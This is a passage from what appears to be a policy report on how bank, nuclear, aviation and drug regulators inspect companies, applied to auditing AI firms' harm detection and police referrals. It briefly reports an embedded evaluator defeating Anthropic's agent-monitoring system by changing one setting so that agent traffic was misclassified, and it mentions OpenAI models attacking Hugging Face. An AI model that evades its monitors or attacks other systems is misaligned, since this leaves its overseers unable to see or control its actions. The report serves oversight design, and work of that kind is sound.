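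Examiners also do their own tests. Under the FFIEC's procedures, they can map the bank's process and follow one alert through it. They check that the bank has enough staff to review its alerts and has not reduced the number of alerts to match its staffing. An AI company that raised a classifier's cut-off because its reviewers were busy would fail this check.

Examiners then sample the bank's decisions not to file and check whether the evidence supports them. They also select customer accounts, read two or three months of statements, and look for unusual activity themselves. If they find some, they check whether the bank's software caught it. Because this test starts from transactions instead of alerts, it can reveal unusual activity the software missed, which a review of closed alerts would not.

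Under the manual, the decision to file is a subjective judgement. If a bank has a sound decision process and follows it, examiners should not criticise a decision not to file unless the failure to file is significant or they find evidence of bad faith. OpenAI could defend its June 2025 decision in a similar way, but only after showing that its process was sound. Under the manual, a committee should also have a clear way to resolve differences of opinion, so an examiner would ask how OpenAI settled its internal disagreement.

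### Validating the monitoring software

Model validation is an independent check that a statistical model suits its purpose and works as its users believe. From 2011 the main American guidance was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the OCC. Validators were to examine whether the model's design made sense, monitor the model in use, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also needed enough independence and standing to challenge the people who built it.

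US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, on 17 April 2026. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring and the analysis of outcomes, but it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

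A government could not extend the new guidance to chatbot companies unchanged, because it leaves out generative AI, AI agents and simple rule-based software. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, so they would probably be excluded as generative AI, and a list of forbidden words would be excluded as rule-based software. SR 11-7 had no exclusion for generative AI and remains a better starting point, even though American banks no longer have to follow it.

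Anti-money-laundering law still requires banks to arrange independent testing, and examiners following the FFIEC's procedures still ask whether somebody independent has validated the monitoring software.

### Trillions of dollars that TD Bank did not monitor

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024 it became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024).

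TD Bank's automated monitoring did not cover 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 2018 and April 2024, as the bank admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*. These were 92% of the bank's transactions and 74% of their total value, and included all domestic transfers through the main electronic clearing system and most cheques. If suspicious transactions had been spread evenly, software that caught 90% of the suspicious ones it examined would have caught only about 7% of the total.

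Some of the monitoring that did exist could hardly ever flag the payments it covered. In 2020 TD added Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. The scenarios flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but Zelle customers could move at most $10,000 in 30 days.

Employees noticed suspicious activity that the software missed. A man known as David moved more than $470 million through the bank, often by depositing cash in other people's accounts, and gave staff over $57,000 in gift cards. On one day in July 2020, he brought $372,000 in cash to a branch in Manhattan and $290,000 to another. One branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Branch staff submitted internal reports about his network, but a manager in the investigations unit told them to stop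 for six months because an investigation was already open. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), some staff took such instructions to mean the activity was acceptable.

The bank was also slow to act after it identified dangerous customers. Between 2018 and 2021, customers received more than $5 billion in accounts that employees had already asked to close. An auditor of a chatbot company should likewise measure how long an account keeps working after a reviewer decides to ban the user.

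TD's programme looked adequate on paper, with a qualified compliance officer, written policies and internal audits. An auditor who read only the documents, as the Canadian AI Safety Institute may have done at OpenAI, could easily have approved it.

### What examiners saw and why the failure lasted

TD's regulators had known about weaknesses for more than a decade. In 2013 the OCC and FinCEN fined the bank $37.5 million for failing to report roughly $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Florida fraud. The OCC also found that TD needed procedures for adding scenarios when new risks appeared. Seven years later the bank's internal auditors found that it still had no such procedures.

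In 2015 the OCC told TD to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank started a project to do this, suspended it in 2016 for lack of resources, revived it and suspended it again, partly because of the cost. TD told the OCC at examinations in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that the new monitoring scenarios were in development, but it never introduced them.

Examiners apparently took much longer to discover how many transactions bypassed the software. FinCEN found that TD's coverage reports wrongly listed domestic electronic transfers as monitored, because nobody had checked which transactions entered the system. In July 2021 executives told the OCC that TD used "scenario based monitoring" for Zelle. This was true, but FinCEN noted that the bank did not describe the thresholds when it cited these scenarios to a regulator.

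An examiner could have exposed the larger gap simply by comparing the number of transactions in TD's ledger with the number that entered the monitoring software. TD made a similar comparison itself when it prepared to replace the software in 2023. Its executives saw at least four presentations on the difference by February 2024 but did not tell regulators. The bank began to deal with the gap only after one of its regulators learned of it.

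The failure lasted mainly because TD held down spending. Senior executives expected each department's budget to stay flat from year to year, which they called the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, although profits rose by about 26%. More alerts would have required more analysts, so from 2014 to 2022 TD added no scenarios and removed at least nine. It had more than 70,000 overdue alerts in 2018, and the next year the global head of the programme proposed to "identify opportunities to scale back review or investigative rigor".

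TD also stopped most of its testing for missed suspicious activity. In 2018, its deputy compliance officer for the US told an oversight committee that the bank examined activity just below each scenario's threshold, a method an auditor could also use with a harm classifier. Another bank had just been punished partly for stopping such tests. But TD had effectively stopped them too, and over the next five years it tested only one of its roughly 40 scenarios. Its internal auditors checked whether some controls existed but not whether staff used them properly.

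The supervisors share some responsibility. The 2013 fine equaled less than 2% of the bank's 2023 profit, and the later findings did not force TD to finish the work. A regulator of AI companies should record each promised repair with a deadline, test the repair, and refuse to accept "in development" as its status three years in a row.

### Penalties, monitors and look-back reviews

In 2024 TD agreed to pay the Department of Justice about $1.89 billion, FinCEN $1.3 billion, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. The authorities credited some of these payments against one another, so TD owed about $3.1 billion in total. It also accepted five years of probation (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

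Two outside monitors oversee TD's repairs, one for three years under the plea agreement and one for four years under FinCEN's order. TD had to propose at least three candidates for the second monitor, but FinCEN chooses and can reject them all. TD pays that monitor but may not hire the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards. METR has a much weaker position at Anthropic, which can end the arrangement.

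FinCEN also ordered a look-back review, in which an independent consultant re-examines old transactions to find those the bank should have reported. The review starts with transactions from 2018 and covers Zelle, high-risk countries and the payments that the software ignored. The consultant must finish by April 2027, and TD then has 90 days to file the missing reports, with one automatic extension of 60 days. The OCC (2024) kept the right to impose another fine based on a look-back's results.

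A look-back at OpenAI would let a government verify that the company had rechecked old cases, as Altman reportedly promised. The order would state which flags to review, which criteria to apply, who does the review and when it ends. The review should begin with the cases most likely to involve a continuing danger, because a full report after two years could come too late to prevent harm.

The OCC put pressure on the whole business by capping the size of TD's US bank and, according to its fact sheet (OCC, 2024), requiring board certification before the bank could pay dividends. The $434 billion asset cap was still in force in 2026, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*. American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation* reports that TD spent $507 million on anti-money-laundering remediation in its 2025 financial year and expected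 to spend a similar amount in 2026. TD has since introduced a new monitoring platform but says that significant work remains.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

When an American online company learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service, it must report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police around the world. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. The law does not require companies to search for any of this.

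NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 of the reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Police would find it very hard to pick out those cases quickly if nobody sorted the reports first.

It is hard to say what share of the reports police can use. NCMEC classifies a report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act, and as "informational" if it does not or if the imagery has already circulated widely. The published totals, 18.8 million and 4.5 million, add up to more than the number of reports received, so they do not give a reliable percentage. NCMEC's *Data Insights* also warns that report numbers do not show how many cases police opened.

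More than 10% of company reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had occurred, so it could not send them to a particular local force. At 12 companies, more than half of the reports had this problem. These companies included Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies (which made Character.AI) and X.AI (which makes Grok).

Amazon's AI business submitted 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data, and NCMEC found no actionable information in them. They made up almost three-quarters of all reports connected with generative AI, so the total was a very misleading measure of the danger. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services and X.AI in early 2026. Similar feedback would also be useful for police referrals.

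NCMEC can reduce its workload because the same images often circulate for years and software can recognise many of the copies. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted in 2025 were unique. Descriptions of planned violence rarely repeat word for word, so staff at a clearing house for chatbot referrals would need to read a far larger share of what it received.

Whether a person reviews material before a company reports it can also affect what police may do with it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that police needed a warrant to open e-mail attachments that Google had reported after an automated match, because no Google employee had looked at them. Investigators could face similar problems if an AI company let software make referrals without human review.

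NCMEC can complain about a poor report, but because it is not a supervisor, it cannot inspect a company's systems or sample the material the company decided not to report. Its figures therefore provide a good deal of information about false alarms and missing details, but almost none about material that companies should have reported and didn't.

### Defensive over-reporting

A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a money launderer, but very little if it reports an honest customer. US law protects the bank from civil liability for the report and forbids it to tell the customer, who therefore has no chance to complain. A cautious compliance officer will tend to file when in doubt. The economist Előd Takáts compared the result to crying wolf, because too many harmless reports make the important ones harder to find.

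Evidence on how often banks file defensive reports is limited. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for a 2018 report. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. The banks had an interest in showing that much of this work was wasted. Investigators can also search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank, so they probably use more than 4%. An unused report is not necessarily defensive, since a reasonable suspicion can turn out to be wrong.

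American regulators have tried to reduce unnecessary reports. Guidance from October 2025 explains that a bank need not report transactions near the $10,000 cash reporting threshold unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the reporting rule, according to NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). Sanction Scanner's *FFIEC BSA/AML Examination Manual Explained* notes that FinCEN proposed making a formal risk assessment compulsory in April 2026. This could help banks justify spending less time on low-risk customers.

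Under the October guidance, banks also don't have to document a decision not to file a report. This saves time on trivial alerts, but examiners need those records to find cases that banks should have reported. As a compromise, a regulator of AI companies could require a written reason only when a case reaches senior staff, as one did at OpenAI in June 2025.

TD's conduct shows that companies also have a reason to report too little. Every alert costs money to review, but filing a report after the review costs little more. A company can therefore save money on detection and still report too many of the few cases its staff see. If AI companies had a duty to report, some might raise their classifiers' cut-offs to flag fewer cases, then refer nearly everything that reached a reviewer. An auditor who watched only the number of referrals would not notice the higher cut-offs.

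The recipients' capacity limits how many reports can be assessed. OpenAI made a little over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. If a low legal threshold multiplied that by 100, police would receive about 80,000 a year from one company. If each first assessment took two hours, the work would require about 100 full-time officers. Any government that lowers the threshold should pay for those officers or a clearing house at the same time.

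### Where the comparison with banks is weak

Chatbot conversations are more private than payments. A bank statement may reveal that somebody visited a clinic, but a conversation may include the diagnosis, the person's fears and what they have not told their family. US examiners can read months of statements for a sample of customers, and banks must give regulators the documents supporting a suspicious activity report without a court order. A government could not safely apply the same powers to conversations. It would need the redaction and on-site access that an audit of closed chatbot cases requires, and probably smaller samples.

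Violence is also much rarer than suspicious payments, so examiners who review ordinary accounts are far more likely to find a missed case than auditors who review ordinary conversations. Launderers usually have to keep moving money, while someone planning a school shooting may attack only once. FinCEN found more than 4,000 transactions by David's network that TD had missed or reported improperly, and each was another chance to catch him. A look-back can help police recover a launderer's money years later, but it may identify a dangerous user too late to prevent an attack.

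Banks must verify their customers' identities, while a chatbot company may know only an e-mail address and a rough location. A correct warning is of little use if police cannot find the person. Identity checks for every chatbot user would help, but they would put off people who want to ask about suicide or abuse anonymously, and they would not guarantee accurate reports. TD's staff knew David by sight, yet the bank left him out of more than 500 cash reports covering over $400 million.

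Finally, a bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can restrict the business without closing it. The OCC's cap on TD's assets gives the bank a reason to finish the required fixes long after it has paid the fines. AI companies generally need no licence to offer a chatbot, so a regulator would need another way to keep up the pressure, such as daily penalties or a court order that stops a company from adding users until it passes a retest.

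## How regulators inspect nuclear plants, aircraft makers and drug companies

Companies need a government's permission to run a reactor, sell an airliner or market a medicine, so regulators can stop their operations as well as fine them. Regulators also have decades of experience in collecting evidence inside companies. American nuclear inspectors work at the plant every day. Aviation regulators let manufacturers' engineers approve much of the design work, and medicines inspectors check each company against a file it keeps on how it monitors side effects.

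### Inspectors who work at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has stationed inspectors at them since the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two. On a typical day, a resident inspector reads the control-room logs and the list of newly reported faults, attends the managers' morning meeting, and walks through part of the plant to compare the equipment with the records. Specialists in subjects such as radiation protection visit from regional offices.

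Federal rules give these inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must give them an office on site, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An official with similar access at OpenAI could have heard about the dispute over the June 2025 account while it was going on.

Inspectors who spend years among the same people may become reluctant to criticise them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore moves its resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most. It also restricts the shares they may own. Resident inspectors report to a regional office, which makes the decisions about their careers.

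Nuclear inspectors grade their findings by colour. For many findings, analysts estimate how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Grade | Added yearly chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator fixes the fault, and inspectors may check the repair |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 | An extra inspection of the causes |
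| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection by a larger team |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | An inspection of the whole site, including its safety culture |

Several lesser findings can bring the same response as one serious finding. In the most severe cases, the NRC keeps the reactor shut until the company running it has dealt with its problems. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Companies know roughly how the NRC will respond to each grade, which makes it harder to put off fixing problems for years, as TD Bank did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise this oversight system to reduce "unnecessary burdens", so some of the details may change.

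### What the inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through cracks and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure coolant.

NRC inspectors worked at the plant while the hole grew. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the inspectors had known about leaking acid and corrosion but had not recognised how serious the signs were. The NRC had assessed the plant as a good performer.

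The NRC's managers also had a chance to intervene. After other plants found similar cracks in 2001, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The operator, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that its managers had acted largely to limit the company's costs. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections of the lid. The reactor stayed shut for two years, and FirstEnergy later paid a $5.45 million fine and another $28 million under an agreement to avoid prosecution.

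Daily access is therefore of limited use if inspectors lack the right expertise. A machine-learning engineer who sat in on OpenAI's discussion in June 2025 might have taken the flagged messages for fiction, whereas a threat assessor would have known what else to ask about the user. Inspectors also need superiors who will act on a warning even when doing so costs the company money.

### How aircraft makers approve their own designs

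*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine industries and found public bodies heavily involved at every stage of aviation auditing. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leaves much of the detailed work to manufacturers, because it has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner and the manufacturers' staff know the designs best.

The FAA and the manufacturer agree on which safety rules apply to a new aircraft. The manufacturer then writes certification plans that describe the tests and analyses it will use to show compliance. The FAA decides which of these tests and analyses to review itself. Authorised engineers at the company examine the results of the rest and sign on the FAA's behalf. The FAA then issues the certificate for the design. The authorised engineers are supposed to apply the FAA's standards, but the manufacturer pays their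 salaries.

This arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

Boeing first designed MCAS to make small adjustments at high speed, then gave it much more power so that it could also work at low speed. The US transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents explaining the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told investigators that they did not.

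The FAA also delegated more of the work as the project went on. Boeing's engineers were responsible for 28 of 87 certification plans at an early stage and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The group with delegated authority had about 1,500 Boeing employees, while the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 people. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS to assess it properly. In a 2016 Boeing survey, which a congressional investigation later published, 39% of the authorised engineers who responded perceived undue pressure.

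After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months later.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

Congress passed a law in December 2020 that requires the FAA to approve each authorised engineer individually. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA can fine them if their managers interfere with the engineers' decisions.

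After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA used its long-standing authority over aircraft production to cap the model's output at 38 a month, and it sent more inspectors into the factories. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a range of violations. In one, a Boeing employee had pressed an authorised colleague to approve an aircraft the colleague had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The proposed fine equalled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The production cap was much more costly, and Boeing had to satisfy the FAA to get it lifted.

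The FAA has since returned some responsibility to Boeing. It renewed the company's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors so that the agency could compare results. It raised the production cap to 42 in October.

An AI regulator could delegate narrowly, by authorising a few experienced threat assessors at each company to call the police without a manager's approval and fining the company if anyone put pressure on them. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the company's specialists in June 2025, which OpenAI denies. Under such a rule, the team would have had no authority to do so. The regulator would still need enough staff to review a sample of the assessors' decisions, including decisions not to call the police.

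### Confidential reports of mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA funds the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976. NASA's analysts read each report, sometimes telephone the sender, and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards.

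The FAA will generally waive the penalty for a pilot's violation if it was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the FAA can still pursue a violation it discovers in another way.

A similar service for AI companies could collect reports of near misses that regulators never hear about. A reviewer might report closing a case too quickly at the end of a shift, or discovering that a translation tool had rendered a threat as a joke. Other companies could then check for the same fault. The service should be separate from the agency that issues fines, and it would need to remove details that identify users or the sender. Even then, if only a dozen people at a company had discussed a case, managers could probably guess who had reported it.

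These reports can't show how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them. They also can't replace mandatory reporting of serious incidents, because a company could describe deliberate neglect as an honest mistake. The protection should apply to individual employees, while the company stays responsible for faults it knew about and did not fix.

### A master file for side-effect monitoring

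Drug companies monitor their medicines after sale because clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. This work resembles harm detection at an AI company. Reports arrive from doctors, patients, journals and helplines. Most turn out to be unrelated to the medicine, and the company has to identify the few that are related.

Every company with a medicine on the EU market must keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how it monitors the safety of its medicines. The file covers the organisation, the sources of safety information, the databases, the written procedures, the contractors and measurements of performance. It also names the qualified person responsible for the system, who must live and work in the EU. If a regulator asks for a copy, the company has seven days to provide one.

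The file must also include the main findings of the company's own audits. A note about each serious fault stays in the file until the company has fully corrected it, so inspectors can see which problems remain open and for how long.

Drug companies have 15 days to report serious suspected reactions, such as those that kill a patient or put one in hospital. Health Canada applies the same limit. In the EU, the 15 days start when anyone working for the company, including a sales representative or contractor, receives the minimum information: an identifiable patient and reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The company can't gain time by leaving the message unread. American banks' deadline for reporting a suspicious transaction, by contrast, starts only when a reviewer decides that the transaction is suspicious.

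Inspectors use the file to plan their visit. If it lists a patient helpline, they can sample recorded calls and check whether each possible side effect mentioned is in the safety database. They then compare the dates of the call and the report. They grade any failures as critical, major or minor, and the company must submit a plan to correct them. In serious cases regulators can suspend or withdraw permission to sell a medicine, and the EU can fine a company up to 5% of its European revenue for certain breaches.

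In 2012, a routine British inspection of the drug company Roche found about 80,000 reports from an American patient-support programme that the company had not assessed for possible side effects. The reports dated back as far as 1997 and included 15,161 deaths, although many of the patients had been seriously ill and nobody had established that the medicines were responsible. The European Medicines Agency opened infringement proceedings, although its review of the reports later found no reason to change its view of the medicines' benefits and risks.

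### What a master file for a safety protocol would contain

An AI company's file could follow the same plan, with a test for each part:

| Part of the file | What the company would record | How an inspector could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Name, deputy, and authority to refer cases | Call the duty number at 3 a.m. on a Sunday |
| Coverage | Every product and customer group, and which classifiers run on each | Send a test message through each product |
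| Detection | Classifier versions, cut-offs and languages | Compare the entries with the live settings |
| Decisions | Referral threshold, reviewers' guidance, and who may overrule whom | Trace a sample of cases from flag to outcome |
| Contractors | Outside firms that review conversations | Visit one and interview its reviewers |
| Performance | Estimated recall, false alarms and delays | Recalculate the figures from raw logs |
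| Open faults | Audit findings not yet corrected, each with a deadline | Retest some that the company marked as fixed |
| Changes | What changed, when, and who approved it | Look for changes in the logs that the file omits |

The coverage entry could have exposed two gaps early: the contractors' chats on which Anthropic ran no biological-weapons classifiers, and the corporate plans whose conversations OpenAI's reviewers largely cannot see. A company that had to list the safeguards on every product would have struggled to overlook either gap, and an inspector could have asked why the company accepted them.

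An AI company couldn't copy the drug industry's deadline directly. In the invented example of 100 million conversations, the classifier raised about 100,000 flags a month, and only 90 concerned real threats. If each flag started a deadline for calling the police, the company would have to report many harmless people. The law could instead set a deadline, starting at the flag, for deciding whether to call. A company might have one hour to read the most urgent cases and a day to read the others, and would have to call the police immediately once a reviewer found that a case met the threshold.

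A master file costs the government little because the company writes and updates it. But inspectors may concentrate on what the file describes, so they also need to start from evidence outside it, such as police records or a list of products from the company's website.

### Staffing, fees, access and power to stop operations

| | Nuclear plants | Aircraft makers | Side-effect monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
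| Staffing | Government inspectors at every site, plus visiting specialists | The manufacturer's engineers, under a much smaller FAA office | The company's staff, with visits by government inspectors |
| Who pays | Operators pay the NRC, which employs the inspectors | Mainly taxpayers and passengers for the FAA, and the manufacturer for its own engineers | Companies, partly through fees to regulators |
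| Access | Daily and unannounced | Continuous for the company's engineers, selective for the FAA | The master file on request, and records and staff during inspections |
| Power to stop | Order a reactor to shut down | Ground a fleet, withhold certificates or cap production | Suspend or withdraw a medicine's authorisation |

The nuclear and aviation industries both pay for much of their own oversight. But a nuclear operator has no say in who its inspectors are or how their careers progress, while Boeing directly employed the engineers who approved its aircraft. A government could charge AI companies for audits without giving them the influence Boeing had, if the money went through the regulator.

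Resident inspectors suit large sites where a mistake could harm thousands of people. A country would struggle to station two at every company that offers a chatbot, but a regulator could place them at the two or three largest companies. It could also require a master file from every company above a certain size and use the files to decide which of the others to visit.

### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

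In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something close to resident inspection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent and committed Anthropic to the arrangement immediately. He was responding to the speed of AI progress and to the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

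*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. By October, Anthropic was using METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

In November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists five principles for a law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of progress. Under his proposal, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run under a defined administrative process, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Democrats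 take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto anything that passed.

Two early trials give some idea of what evaluators can find on site. In one, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The employee found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider with a copy of the monitoring policy would almost certainly have missed it.

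The second trial was less successful. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Even on site, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, and OpenAI has since accepted it as one.

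### Objections to the proposal

SE Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act like a bank supervisor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers valuable compensation. METR also has only about 35 employees, which makes it much smaller than a company with thousands. These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor, though they don't prove that METR's reports are biased. A government also has less reason to trust an evaluator that the company chose.

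A law could deal with part of this problem. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder. Another model is the American rule that some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

Companies also object that on-site evaluators may overhear trade secrets or find misconduct that leads to lawsuits. A US court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach (Charnock et al.). OpenAI already faces lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, so it might reasonably fear that an evaluator's notes on its referral decisions would end up in court. While participation is voluntary, companies that admit evaluators take on legal risks that others avoid. A legal requirement to admit them would remove that disadvantage.

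To limit these risks, Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, company-owned computers and narrow rights of redaction. They also raise the possibility of exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. Such clauses would reassure companies, but they would defeat the purpose of an audit, because a company would be most tempted to leave when the findings were bad. Nuclear operators cannot withdraw from NRC inspections, even after a red finding.

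Their main recommendations are stricter. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A company that refused a request for information would have to give its reasons. Unresolved concerns would go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the board did nothing. The plan resembles the NRC's escalating responses, except that it does not specify in advance what the government must do.

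Access also doesn't guarantee sound methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in the question because it is in early talks to become an evaluator for Anthropic, but the Davis-Besse case supports her point about expertise.

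Amodei's proposal is mainly about catastrophic risks. Evaluators who verify a company's commitments could in principle check OpenAI's promise to notify the police about imminent and credible threats. Charnock and colleagues also want them to examine whether staff properly review and escalate flags about AI agents, which requires some of the same methods as auditing the review of flags about users. But the evaluators would need to include threat assessors and have permission to read private conversations. Without a government's legal powers, they would also depend on the company to include police referrals in their assignment.

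### What AI lacks

The NRC can grade a fault because engineers have decades of operating data and detailed models of how reactors fail. Nobody can calculate how much a higher classifier cut-off raises the yearly chance of a school shooting. An AI regulator could start with cruder grades based on what it can measure, such as the share of planted test cases a company catches or the number of urgent cases that waited more than a day. These grades would involve more judgement than the NRC's, and companies would dispute them more often.

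AI products also change much faster than reactors or aircraft. The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, and most American reactors are decades old. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier but now produce most of the software written at the leading AI companies. A company might replace a harm-detection system before a regulator finished certifying it the way the FAA certifies an aircraft. Resident inspectors and a regularly updated master file work better when products change often. The regulator could also require a new test whenever a company changed a cut-off or replaced a classifier.

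AI companies' mistakes are also harder to notice. Investigators examine every airliner crash, so they eventually find dangerous designs. If a chatbot company fails to report a dangerous user who never attacks anyone, or whose chatbot use the police never discover, people outside the company may never learn of the error. Audits would therefore have to provide much of the evidence that accidents provide in aviation.

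Most AI companies need no licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should require approval for frontier AI, and Amodei's proposed power to block models would have a similar effect. But blocking a new model would be poorly suited to fixing a slow review queue, which affects models already in use. A licence to run a large chatbot would suit the problem better, because the regulator could attach conditions, such as a complete master file and enough reviewers. Existing services would need time to comply, since refusing a licence overnight could cut off millions of people.

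Canada could not easily copy the NRC's use of resident inspectors, because an inspector at OpenAI would have to work in San Francisco, where Canadian inspectors have no legal authority. As a partial solution, Canada's Parliament could adapt the EU's rule for drug companies and require each large chatbot operator to name a qualified person living in Canada, who would be responsible for the master file and have direct access to the company's records. Inspectors in Ottawa could then question that person under oath without an American court's help, but the person would know about a decision made in San Francisco only if colleagues there had recorded it.

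## Who does the auditing, and how many people it takes

A qualified person living in Canada could answer an inspector's questions, but Canada would still need inspectors. A government can employ auditors itself, let each AI company hire a private firm, or choose the firm and make the company pay.

Government auditors can use legal powers and don't depend on the companies they audit for business. But governments hire slowly and may pay too little to attract people who understand classifiers. A private firm that the company picks can start sooner, though it may lose next year's contract if this year's report is harsh. If the regulator picks the firm, the company can't reward leniency, but the regulator has to run tenders, check the firms' work and find enough firms with no ties to the companies they audit.

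### Who audits in nine other industries

Stein and colleagues used their nine case studies to work out which auditors suit which AI audits. Eight are American: airliners, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regulation of large online platforms.

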